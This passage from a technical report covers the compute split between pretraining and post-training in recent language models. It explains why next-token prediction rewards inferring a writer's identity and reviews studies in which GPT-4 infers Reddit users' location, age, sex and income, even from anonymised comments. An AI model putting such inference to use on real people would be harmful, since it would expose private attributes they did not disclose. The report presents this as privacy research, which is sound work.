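*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a successor to DeepSeek-V3, gives a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. If pretraining cost about as much as it did for DeepSeek-V3, post-training grew from 5,000 GPU-hours to more than 266,000 in a year. Pretraining would still cost far more.

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists figures for another Chinese model, MiniMax-M1. Its reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 GPUs, or about 258,000 GPU-hours. Before that, its developer had continued pretraining an existing model on 7.5 trillion tokens. The guide gives no GPU-hours for this stage, but it would have taken about 1.7 million at DeepSeek-V3's efficiency, adjusted for the number of active parameters. On that estimate, reinforcement learning took about 15% as many GPU-hours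 as the continued pretraining, and the percentage would be lower if the original model's pretraining were included.

xAI's launch page, *Grok 4* (2025), describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with more than ten times the compute used before. It gives no GPU-hours, so "pretraining scale" could mean that the two stages used similar amounts of compute, or only that reinforcement learning ran on a cluster of the size normally used for pretraining. Either way, xAI used much more compute for reinforcement learning than DeepSeek had for DeepSeek-V3.

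The clearest claim that post-training has overtaken pretraining comes from Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Its *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) states that the model's post-training used more compute than its base model's pretraining. Cursor had scaled up reinforcement learning by a factor of 20 over the previous version, on the same base model. If that factor refers to compute, and reinforcement learning made up nearly all of the post-training, then reinforcement learning for the previous version had already used at least 5% as much compute as pretraining.

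Cursor doesn't name the base model or give either amount, so outsiders can't check the claim. It is plausible, because pretraining takes little compute if the base model has few active parameters or was trained on relatively little text, and reinforcement learning on long programming tasks takes a lot. The claim doesn't show that the largest models have reached the same point.

In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (January 2026) estimated that Alibaba's Qwen team was using about 5% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. They thought Google had probably used less than 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and more for Gemini 3. These are analysts' estimates with no published calculation.

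| Model | Post-training relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% | Published GPU-hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Probably under 5% | Estimate by Kourabi and Patel |
| Olmo 3 32B, reasoning | About 10%, or 20% with the whole extension | GPU-hours from the audit and reported durations |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10% | Developer's statement |
| Grok 4 | "Pretraining scale" for reinforcement learning | Developer's statement, no amounts |
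| Composer 1.5 | Over 100% | Developer's statement, no amounts |

In the percentages for DeepSeek-V3 and Olmo 3, pretraining includes any midtraining and context extension. The other sources may divide the stages differently.

A company can also use one base model for several products. Kourabi and Patel believe that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model, and that post-training alone produced 18 months of improvement. If so, OpenAI paid for pretraining once and for reinforcement learning several times. Post-training could then cost more than pretraining in total, even if no single post-training run did.

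Some companies don't pay for pretraining at all. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Composer 2.5 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot paid for the pretraining, and Cursor paid for what came afterwards. Further training will nearly always be the largest part of Cursor's own spending on the model, but it may not be the largest part of the model's total cost.

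### How much a model learns for the money

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that a model receives far less information per GPU-hour from reinforcement learning than from pretraining, so high spending on reinforcement learning doesn't mean the model learns as much from it. During pretraining, identifying the next token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes at most about 16 bits, and Ord estimates that a token still provides about 3 bits once the model predicts most text fairly well.

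In reinforcement learning on a task that the model either passes or fails, the whole answer provides at most one bit. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the result carries

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits on average. This is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 when it succeeds 90% of the time and 0.08 at 99%. With an answer of 10,000 tokens, the model gets at most 0.0001 bits per token. For long tasks that take a million tokens, it gets at most a millionth of a bit. Ord puts the overall disadvantage at between a thousand and a million times, and expects it to grow as developers train models on longer tasks.

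Olmo 3's figures fall within that range. At over 10,000 tokens per answer, 18.7 billion tokens make at most 1.87 million answers. If each answer received a pass or fail, reinforcement learning supplied at most 1.87 million bits (about 234 kilobytes), or roughly 20 bits per GPU-hour. At 3 bits per token, pretraining supplied about 2 terabytes, or 16 million bits per GPU-hour, which is about 800,000 times as many per GPU-hour as reinforcement learning.

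The figure of 3 bits overstates what the model can learn, however, because much of the loss is entropy that training can't remove. By the loss formula from the previous section, a model like Olmo 3 would end training with a loss only 0.153 nats (0.22 bits) above that entropy. Using 0.22 bits instead of 3 for the whole run would lower the ratio to about 60,000. That ratio is still large, and 0.22 bits understates what the model could learn early in training, when its loss was much higher.

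Ord raises several objections to his own argument. The numbers are upper limits, and a model may learn much less from either kind of training. Developers can also give partial credit, which provides more than one bit per answer. And some bits are more useful than others. Whether the model solved the problem is always relevant to solving it, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board usually isn't. The example is less convincing if the aim is to learn about people, because a comment's wording is often the only evidence of who wrote it.

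Cursor describes a way around the limit of one bit per answer. When Composer 2.5 made a mistake during a long task, such as calling a tool that didn't exist, software inserted a hint at that point, for instance a list of the available tools. Cursor then trained the model to match, without the hint, the probabilities it had produced with the hint. This gives the model feedback on each token in the faulty step, in addition to the score for the whole task. Cursor introduced the method because answers can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and a single final score gives little indication of what went wrong. That supports Ord's diagnosis, but the added feedback weakens his conclusion.

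A further reply is that the model may not need much information at this stage. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how much has to be added to a model before it performs well on a task. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at a score $\delta$, given a model with parameters $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score using the model:

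$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{length}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

The program can contain training examples, changes to the parameters or a prompt, and all of these count towards its length. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers looked for short programs that worked. They found that a program as short as 151 kilobytes could be enough for strong performance on some tasks among school maths, translation and following instructions. That is less than the 234 kilobytes that Olmo 3 could have received from reinforcement learning by the calculation above.

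The comparison is suggestive, but reinforcement learning didn't produce the short programs, and the tasks were easier than the long ones that concern Ord. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found that a model that had only been pretrained could need a program of megabytes or gigabytes to reach its best performance. After post-training, much shorter programs reached the same performance. Post-training therefore made the model's abilities much easier to use, even if pretraining had supplied most of what they depended on.

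Ord thinks reinforcement learning has succeeded because it teaches narrow skills very well. He predicts that models will improve on the subjects developers choose for it, such as maths and programming, with fewer unexpected gains elsewhere. This is a reason to expect pretraining to remain the main source of broad knowledge, but it doesn't establish which stage will cost more, because a developer may spend heavily on an inefficient stage if nothing else produces the skill that customers want.

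### Experiments cost more than final runs

The comparisons so far cover only final runs, except that Olmo 3's nine days of post-training include repeated attempts. Before a final run, developers test data mixes, learning rates and model designs, and some of their runs fail. Morrison and colleagues added up the compute used for this development work for both sizes of Olmo 3.

| Stage | Total GPU-hours | Final runs | Share spent on development |
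|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,452 | 1,284,762 | 68.5% |
| Midtraining and data mixing | 2,481,054 | 62,183 | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 299,635 | 21,293 | 92.9% |
| Preference training | 67,269 | 1,947 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,412,630 | 115,142 | 91.8% |
| Total | 8,335,040 | 1,485,329 | 82.2% |

Pretraining accounts for 86% of the GPU-hours in the final runs but only 49% of all GPU-hours. Its experiments can use small models, and its final run is too expensive to repeat. Post-training runs are cheap enough to repeat many times, so reinforcement learning rises from 8% of GPU-hours in the final runs to 17% of the total.

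The second row is difficult to assign because it combines midtraining with experiments on data mixing, some of which may have helped to choose the pretraining data. If all of it belongs with pretraining, the next-token stages account for 79% of the total. If none of it does, pretraining is still the largest row, but slightly smaller than all the others combined.

The table also leaves out synthetic data generation. The team used 4.9 million GPU-hours on the Frontier supercomputer to create examples for fine-tuning and preference training and to filter problems for reinforcement learning. Those hours aren't comparable with the others, because Frontier has different processors. Assuming 200 watts per processor, Morrison and colleagues estimate that this work emitted 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 647 tonnes for all the final runs, including pretraining. If all of this work counts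 as post-training, post-training emitted more than the final pretraining runs.

Morrison and colleagues had earlier found that development used about half of all compute for models with a simpler training process. The share then rose to 82.2%, which they attribute to the larger number of stages, each with its own settings to test. That explanation is reasonable, but the comparison covers only two groups of models from one institute. An institute that publishes its research may also run more comparisons than a company that only needs a product.

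Company accounts support a similar conclusion, though the method is very different. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, compares the cost of released models with total spending on research compute.

| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
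| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The totals for Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese companies, come from documents they published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The figure for OpenAI is an earlier estimate by Epoch AI. To estimate the final runs of the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu matched each spending period with models released a quarter later and converted their FLOP into dollars:

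$$\text{cost}=\frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second}\times\text{utilisation}\times3600}\times\text{price per GPU-hour}$$

They didn't know the utilisation or the price, so they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. For pretraining, the values were centred on a utilisation of roughly 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. For reinforcement learning, the main text gives a utilisation of 5% to 20%, but the appendix gives 1% to 10%. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used about 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP in 95,900 GPU-hours, a utilisation of around 1.4%, which fits the appendix's range better.

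MiniMax's share is the least certain because it depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, but that is too low because the company's total still includes whatever it spent on developing them. Z.ai's total covers only computing services bought from other companies, so it may leave out some of its research.

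None of these percentages shows how much went to pretraining, because a final run in this analysis includes both pretraining and post-training, and the rest of the budget includes synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. The percentages are also shares of spending, not FLOP. Experiments usually use processors less efficiently than a long final run, so their share of the FLOP is probably lower than their share of the money.

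Morrison and colleagues note that their 82.2% falls within the 77% to 90% that Denain and Wu's figures imply for everything other than final runs. This agreement makes it more likely that final runs generally use a minority of research compute. But Morrison and colleagues count GPU-hours for a single family of language models, while Denain and Wu's figures cover whole companies with several kinds of product, so the close match may be partly luck.

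### The claim that survives

Pretraining usually takes more GPU-hours than any other stage in the final training of a language model that starts from random parameters. In the two detailed breakdowns, the next-token stages took 99.8% of the GPU-hours for DeepSeek-V3 and 91% for Olmo 3's reasoning model, and the main pretraining stage alone took most of them in both cases. Composer 1.5 is a reported exception and Grok 4 a possible one, and pretraining may not remain the largest stage for models trained on very long tasks.

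Olmo 3's pretraining is still the largest item in GPU-hours when development is included, at just under half of the total. Nobody has published a similar breakdown for a leading commercial model, and one can't be worked out from company accounts. The claim that pretraining is the largest item doesn't apply to a developer that downloads someone else's base model, because another company paid for the pretraining.

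## Why predicting text rewards inferring who wrote it

Inferring something about the writer lowers the next-token loss because different people continue the same words differently, even though the loss has no term for guessing the writer correctly.

### Prediction as an average over speakers

Let $s$ stand for the facts about the speaker and the setting that affect the text, such as nationality, trade, purpose, audience and date. These are *latent variables*, meaning that they shaped the text but don't appear in it. The best possible prediction of the next token is

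$$p(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_s p(s\mid x_{<t})\,p(x_t\mid x_{<t},s)$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text so far. The last factor is the probability that a speaker of kind $s$ would write $x_t$ next. The factor before it is the probability that the speaker is of kind $s$, given the text so far. Like the chain rule, this equation involves no approximation. Each new token then changes the weights by Bayes' rule:

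$$p(s\mid x_{\le t})=p(s\mid x_{<t})\,\frac{p(x_t\mid x_{<t},s)}{p(x_t\mid x_{<t})}$$

Each token adds weight to the kinds of speaker who were more likely than the average candidate to write it. In the Golf owner's reply, the pound sign adds weight to British writers, which raises the probability of British garage prices later. *Speaker inference* means using the text in this way to narrow down who is writing and in what setting.

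Suppose that there are two equally common writers. When a word has both a British and an American spelling, one of them uses the British spelling 95% of the time and the other 5%. Before any evidence, the chance of a British spelling is 50%, so the expected loss is 0.693 nats. After one British spelling, the first writer has a weight of 95%, and the chance that the next such word is British is

$$0.95\times0.95+0.05\times0.05=0.905$$

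The expected loss on that word is 0.314 nats. Someone who knew who the writer was would still have an expected loss of 0.199 nats on every such word, because neither writer is perfectly consistent.

| Word with two spellings | Expected loss, never inferring the writer | Expected loss, inferring the writer | Total cost so far of not being told, never inferring | Total cost so far of not being told, inferring |
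|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| Second | 0.693 | 0.314 | 0.989 | 0.610 |
| Third | 0.693 | 0.252 | 1.484 | 0.664 |
| Fourth | 0.693 | 0.215 | 1.979 | 0.680 |

The last column approaches 0.693 nats but never exceeds it. The column before it grows by 0.495 nats with every word and reaches 49.5 nats after 100 words.

### The cost of not being told

The same result holds for any set of speakers. An ideal predictor that knows the speaker has a loss of $-\ln p(x\mid s)$ on the whole document $x$, and one that doesn't has a loss of $-\ln p(x)$. The average difference is

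$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(x\mid s)}{p(x)}\right]=I(S;X)=H(S)-H(S\mid X)$$

This is the *mutual information* between speaker and document, which measures how much the document reveals about the speaker. $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the speaker before the document begins, and $H(S\mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains at the end. The mutual information therefore can't exceed $H(S)$, however long the document is. With a billion equally likely speakers, $H(S)$ is 20.7 nats, or about 0.02 nats per token for a document of 1,000 tokens.

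A similar limit applies to each document, because $p(x)$ is a sum that includes $p(s)\,p(x\mid s)$. If one kind of speaker writes one document in a million, an ideal predictor that isn't told the kind of speaker loses at most $\ln 1{,}000{,}000$, or 13.8 nats, on any of their documents compared with one that is told. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, cites a bound of the same form for a mixture of $N$ transformers, where the error after $\tau$ tokens is at most $\log(N)/\tau$.

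These limits are for an ideal predictor, so they don't show how well a real network infers the writer or how strongly training pushes it to learn to. If words with two spellings made up one token in 100, inferring the writer would save a little under 0.005 nats per token in a long document. That is about half the predicted difference in loss between the 32-billion-parameter and 91-billion-parameter models compared earlier. A small network that still has grammar and common facts to learn could easily fail to learn from such a weak signal. Distinguishing two people who write identically would not reduce the loss at all.

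### A small network and three kinds of author

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested whether a network would learn to infer authors without labels. He imagined an encyclopedia written by three equally common types of author. Type A believes one set of statements, type B believes another, and type O believes everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten statements that its author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and used them to train an LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a fixed-size summary of the text forward from token to token.

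The articles the trained network generated were nearly always as coherent as a single author's. Type A could have written 31% of them, type B could have written 33%, and only type O could have written the remaining 36%. Andreas then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's internal numbers. The probe identified the author type of new articles with 98% accuracy from the network's state at the fifth token.

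That is probably about as accurate as any method could be. Suppose that the two sets of statements are equally large and don't overlap, and that each statement is one token. One type O author in 16 will happen to begin with five statements from the same set, which makes the article so far indistinguishable from one by type A or B. Even an ideal classifier would therefore identify only 97.9% of authors correctly.

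Andreas also changed the network's state to see whether its output would change to match. When he set the starting state to the average state for type A articles, 89% of the generated articles were type A and the rest were type O. The type O articles may have appeared because the average included states from early in an article. After one statement from set A, type A is only twice as likely as type O, while type B is already ruled out.

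The experiment shows that next-token training can produce an internal record of the author that also affects the output. But the task was easy, because there were only three types of author, almost every statement was a strong clue, and the network had nothing else to learn.

### The sentiment neuron

An earlier experiment used text by real people. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained the product-review model mentioned in the history of pretraining. It was an LSTM with 4,096 internal units, trained on 82 million Amazon reviews without star ratings for about a month on four GPUs.

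A single unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable. The researchers tested it on film reviews from IMDB, a different site. A simple threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of them correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units, so the unit's value contained nearly everything the network had kept about sentiment. When the researchers fixed that value at +1, the network generated favourable reviews, and when they fixed it at −1, it generated unfavourable ones. The unfavourable reviews sometimes contained a favourable sentence, perhaps because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

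Radford and colleagues suggest that the network learned sentiment because sentiment is very useful for predicting the rest of a review. This fits the mixture argument, since a reviewer who has just complained about the stitching will probably complain about something else. Radford and colleagues don't know why the network used a single unit for sentiment, but they suspect that the design of an LSTM encourages it.

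What the network learned depended on its training text. On Yelp reviews of local businesses, it scored 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a method based on counting phrases. The researchers point out that a network can learn little about hospitality or location from product reviews.

Andreas reasonably interprets the unit as recording the reviewer's intention to praise or criticise. But reviewers usually state their opinion openly, and Radford and colleagues describe the unit as a running estimate of *local* sentiment, so it may track the tone of the current passage more than any lasting fact about the person. The experiment is therefore better evidence that networks learn whatever helps predict the text than that they build a representation of the writer.

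### In-context learning as inference about the source

Xie, Liang and colleagues propose in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) that GPT-3 also infers a latent variable when it picks up a task from examples in its input, an ability called in-context learning. In their theory, each training document has a hidden "concept" that governs which tokens follow which. A biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. Given a list of names with nationalities, the model infers the concept and continues the pattern. Their equation is the mixture above with concepts in place of speakers.

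The theory also predicts that the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. In the spelling example, each new word typically divides the relative weight of the wrong writer by about 14. However, a list of examples isn't a natural document, and the joins between examples can mislead the model. Xie and colleagues prove that the inference still succeeds if each example supplies more information about the concept than the joins obscure.

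To test the theory, the researchers generated 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, from five concepts. Transformers and LSTMs trained on these documents were more accurate when prompts contained more or longer examples. When a transformer was trained on documents from only one concept, adding examples to the prompt didn't help. This supports the argument about speakers, because identifying the source doesn't improve a model's predictions if all its training text comes from the same one. In-context learning also failed on concepts missing from the training data. A model might similarly make wrong inferences about a person whose writing is unlike anything in its corpus.

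Loss was a poor guide to how well a network inferred the concept:

| Network, with a vocabulary of 50 tokens | Loss on new documents | Accuracy with 64 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% |

Xie and colleagues emphasise that the 16-layer transformer was more accurate than the 12-layer one at the same loss, but the two results' uncertainty ranges overlap. The LSTM's advantage is clearer, since it was far more accurate than either transformer despite a slightly higher loss. The small transformer's inference was far from ideal. Rearranging the same four examples changed its accuracy by 10% to 40%, although their order contained no information about the concept.

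*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) compares transformers with an ideal predictor on synthetic data. An ideal predictor's loss falls along a known curve as the context grows, and the transformers' losses approached this curve during training. The paper's framework also allows for several sources. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account from toy data to large language models.

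### Belief states

An ideal predictor needs to keep information that doesn't affect its prediction of the next token but helps it predict later ones. For example, when the next word is almost certainly "the", whoever is writing, a model that discarded its evidence about the writer would predict "the" just as well, but it would be worse at predicting whether a later word is spelled "colour" or "color".

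Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers keep this kind of information. They generated text with hidden Markov models, processes that move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. A *belief state* is the list of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states after seeing the tokens so far. If $\eta$ is the current list and $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of emitting token $x$ while moving from each state to each other state, then seeing $x$ changes the list to

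$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule again, for a hidden state that can change with every token.

Their first process had three hidden states. The ideal observer's probabilities for the three states add up to 1, so they can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and for this process the possible points form a fractal. The researchers trained a transformer on the tokens and then fitted a linear map from its final layer's 64 numbers at each position to the ideal observer's probabilities. The mapped points reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled which probabilities were paired with which inputs, the map no longer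 reproduced the fractal, so the fractal wasn't an artefact of the fitting.

The second process had 36 belief states, many of which gave the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the ideal belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between the transformer's representations, while distances between the next-token predictions explained only 31%. The transformer therefore kept distinctions between states that it would have merged if it had kept only its next prediction. The researchers had to combine the numbers from all the layers to recover the belief states, because no single layer contained all the information.

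Shai and colleagues apply the framework to people by treating each user in the training data as a separate process. The model then has to infer which user is writing and what state that user is currently in. They suggest measuring how fast a model adapts to a user by how quickly its uncertainty about the next token falls.

They didn't test this on people. Their processes had three to five hidden states and two or three possible tokens, and they point out that an exact belief state for natural language would not fit in a real model, which would have to compress it. They showed that the information is present but didn't test whether the transformer updates it by Bayes' rule. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) takes up that question and interprets attention as the operation that moves information between positions to build the belief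 state. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) looks for the same structure in large pretrained models and finds that it develops as the models process a sequence. Its data are still sequences from hidden Markov models, not people's writing.

### Training with the source supplied

If a model already infers the source from the text, telling it the source should reduce its loss only slightly once the document is long enough. Hu, Hua and colleagues tested this in *SAM* (2017) by giving a recurrent network the title of each text, and then both the title and the author. Adding the author lowered perplexity from 118.3 to 114.1 on Chinese news and from 7.56 to 7.08 on song lyrics. This reduced loss by 0.036 and 0.066 nats per word, respectively.

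The news result shows how far that network was from ideal inference. Articles in the corpus averaged about 430 words, so knowing the author's name reduced the network's loss by about 15.5 nats per article. The 70,000 training articles had at most 70,000 authors, so not being told the author would increase an ideal predictor's loss by at most $\ln 70{,}000$, or 11.2 nats, per article. The network's loss apparently increased by more than that because it failed to use clues in the text. The version with author labels also had extra parameters, which may explain some of the difference.

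Modern experiments usually give the model a document's website instead of its author. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. They trained models with 1.6 billion parameters and tested them without domain names.

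| Training | Tokens | Perplexity | Average score on ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 160 billion | 13.2 | 55.7 |
| Standard, longer | 240 billion | 12.9 | 56.7 |
| With domain names | 160 billion | 13.3 | 56.7 |

A model trained with the labels matched the benchmark score of a standard model trained on 50% more text, but the labels didn't lower perplexity. The mixture argument gives a reason to expect no drop in perplexity, because the test text had no labels and the best possible loss on unlabelled text doesn't depend on how a model was trained. The one-point benchmark gain comes from one run per setting, although the method also helped with other corpora and model sizes.

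Replacing each domain name with a random string worked just as well, so the labels only had to show which documents came from the same place, not that Wikipedia, for example, is an encyclopedia. Short topic descriptions generated by another language model did about as well, with an average of 56.6, although everything in them was already in the document. These results suggest that labels help by giving the model information at the start that it would otherwise have to infer along the way, and that ordinary pretraining at this scale doesn't organise documents by source as well as it could. Gao and colleagues offer a similar explanation and a second one, that the model learns to give more weight to useful sources.

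Labels can also make a model worse at inferring the source for itself. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated sentences from 32 artificial grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules. They trained some models without labels and others with labels on half of the sentences, revealing one, three or all five of the choices. They then gave each model the beginning of an unlabelled sentence and measured how often it completed the sentence grammatically.

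| Choices revealed in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt | 50-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

With five-token prompts, the models trained with three or five labels almost always failed, and probes could identify the grammar from their internal activations only about as often as by chance. With longer prompts, they did about as well as the model trained without labels, or better. Average loss on unlabelled text didn't reveal this difference, because it was nearly the same for all the models. This is some of the most direct evidence that next-token training rewards inferring the source, because models learned to infer it from little text when they had no other way to identify it, and learned this less well when they could often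 read it from a label.

### Can text alone teach intent?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form (the text itself) has no way to learn meaning, which they define as the relation between a piece of text and what the speaker intends to communicate. The Golf owner may want to spare a stranger an expensive repair, but a language model's training data contain only the reply.

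Andreas accepts that the model never observes the intent, but replies that the intent leaves traces in the text. He describes writing in three steps. A person has beliefs $B$ and desires $D$, forms an intention $I$ on the basis of them, and produces an utterance $U$. A corpus is then a sample from

$$p(U)=\sum_{B,D,I}p(B,D)\,p(I\mid B,D)\,p(U\mid I)$$

which is the mixture again, with beliefs, desires and intentions as the latent variables. In one of his examples, a text begins with the claim that the best evidence for rutabagas being sentient is about to follow. To continue it well, a model has to predict what else a person with this odd belief would say, even if almost nobody in the corpus holds it.

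Andreas's claim is narrower than the one Bender and Koller reject. He argues that models sometimes form partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these affect the output, but not that the model as a whole has intentions of its own. In his toy experiment, the network produces both type A and type B articles without being committed to either set of statements. He also acknowledges that the experiments he reviews cover narrow aspects of a speaker's state, almost entirely in English, and that learning latent variables without labels is notoriously difficult.

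The reply refutes the claim that text contains no usable information about intent. Andreas's network told the authors apart using only their text, and people often state their intentions outright, as when someone writes that they are posting to warn others. But the objection is still strong if it is about what connects the model's internal numbers to the world. The researchers, not the network, established that one state meant "type A" and that one unit meant "favourable", and they needed labels to do it. Pretraining also cannot recover an intention that leaves no trace in anyone's writing.

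### Correct predictions without a separate speaker variable

The mixture equation describes the best predictions, not how a network computes them. A model could predict as if it had inferred a speaker without storing anything that corresponds to one. It might learn separately that British spellings tend to follow British spellings, that pound signs tend to follow British spellings, and so on for each pair of clues. With 100 clues, it would have to learn up to 4,950 pairs, whereas a shared variable for the kind of speaker would need only 100 links. This difference is a reason to expect gradient descent to produce something like the shared variable, but it doesn't prove that it will.

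Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen parameters that predicted their second process perfectly, even though no linear map could recover its belief states. Trained transformers did represent belief states linearly, but the task didn't require it. They also note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate exactly the same text, so even perfect prediction doesn't determine which hidden causes a network represents.

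A network could represent a speaker's nationality, trade and mood separately, or it could represent only familiar combinations, such as an irritated British car owner. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) concludes from synthetic data that transformers represent the parts separately. Real traits are harder to separate because they often occur together in the corpus. If nearly everyone who writes about a droning Golf and quotes prices in pounds is both British and a car owner, representing the two facts separately would do little to improve a model's predictions.

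## Testing whether a model can tell who wrote a text

The belief-state experiments used artificial text, where the researchers knew exactly what produced each token. To run a similar test on real writing, researchers need to know something about who wrote each text, so that they can check a model's guesses.

### Designing a fair test

*Attribute inference* means guessing a fact about the writer, such as age or home city. *Authorship attribution* and *account linking* mean working out which texts come from the same person. Naming that person is a separate task. These tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Guessing a writer's sex takes one bit of information if both sexes are equally common, while picking one account out of 89,000 takes up to 16.4 bits.

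Researchers have to remove names, usernames and links from the texts, or the model can copy the answer. Ideally, the model also shouldn't have trained on the texts. If its corpus included the Golf owner's other posts, it might have memorized where he lives rather than inferring it from his reply.

A score also means little without a baseline. Suppose 90 of the 100 people on a car forum are men. A program that always answers "man" is right 90% of the time, but it's right about all the men and none of the women, so its average accuracy over the two groups is 50%. A model that relies on stereotypes about who likes cars can get a similarly high score. Researchers can guard against this by reporting accuracy for each group and comparing the model with a program that always gives the most common answer, a simple word-counting program and human readers.

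### Inferring attributes from Reddit comments

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, asked nine language models to infer eight attributes of 520 Reddit users from their comments. The researchers made the answer key themselves by reading the 5,814 comments, which took about 112 hours. They tested the models on the 1,066 labels they felt at least quite certain about. GPT-4 did best:

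| Attribute | Labels tested | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |
| All | 1,066 | 85.5% |

GPT-4 reached 95.2% with three guesses. Llama 2 scored 51% with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion. In one example, a commenter complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the person lives in Melbourne, where drivers often have to make one.

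GPT-4's overall accuracy depends partly on the mix of questions. Sex and relationship status have few possible answers and make up 42% of the labels. Without them, the accuracy is about 78%. The income result is based on 40 labels, so the true accuracy for income could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 76%.

Staab and colleagues estimate that a model does this work at a hundredth of the cost of human readers and in 1/240 of the time. Accuracy is harder to compare, because the model is scored against labels that human readers assigned. If a commenter lied about his age and the researchers believed him, a model that gave the same false age would be marked correct. The human readers also had more information than the model, since they could look up unfamiliar references and see which forum each comment came from. They needed the forum's name to infer 51 of the labels, and GPT-4 got many of these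 from the comments alone. GPT-4 also beat all earlier methods by a wide margin on tweets from a 2018 author-profiling competition, which came with their own labels.

The 85.5% figure doesn't apply to the average commenter. Staab and colleagues chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal facts, and even there the labels they tested cover only about a quarter of the 4,160 possible user-attribute pairs. The comments date from 2012 to early 2016, so GPT-4 may have trained on them. The researchers found no memorised text apart from a few common links and quotations, so GPT-4 was probably not reciting the comments, though training on them could still have helped in less obvious ways.

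The researchers then ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser that deletes places, dates, ages, organisations and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%, which is still high for text without place names. On the labels that humans had found easiest, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9%, probably because many of those commenters had stated the fact outright. Staab and colleagues also report that anonymising made little difference to the hardest labels, where accuracy fell from 69.2% to 61.5%, but there were only 13 of these labels, and the number of correct answers fell from 9 to 8. Levels 2 and 3 on the researchers' five-level difficulty scale had more labels, and accuracy there fell by 19 and 14 points, which is better evidence that indirect clues survive. At level 4, where the human readers had often needed to look something up, accuracy fell by 32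 points, probably because the anonymiser had deleted names that revealed the answer.

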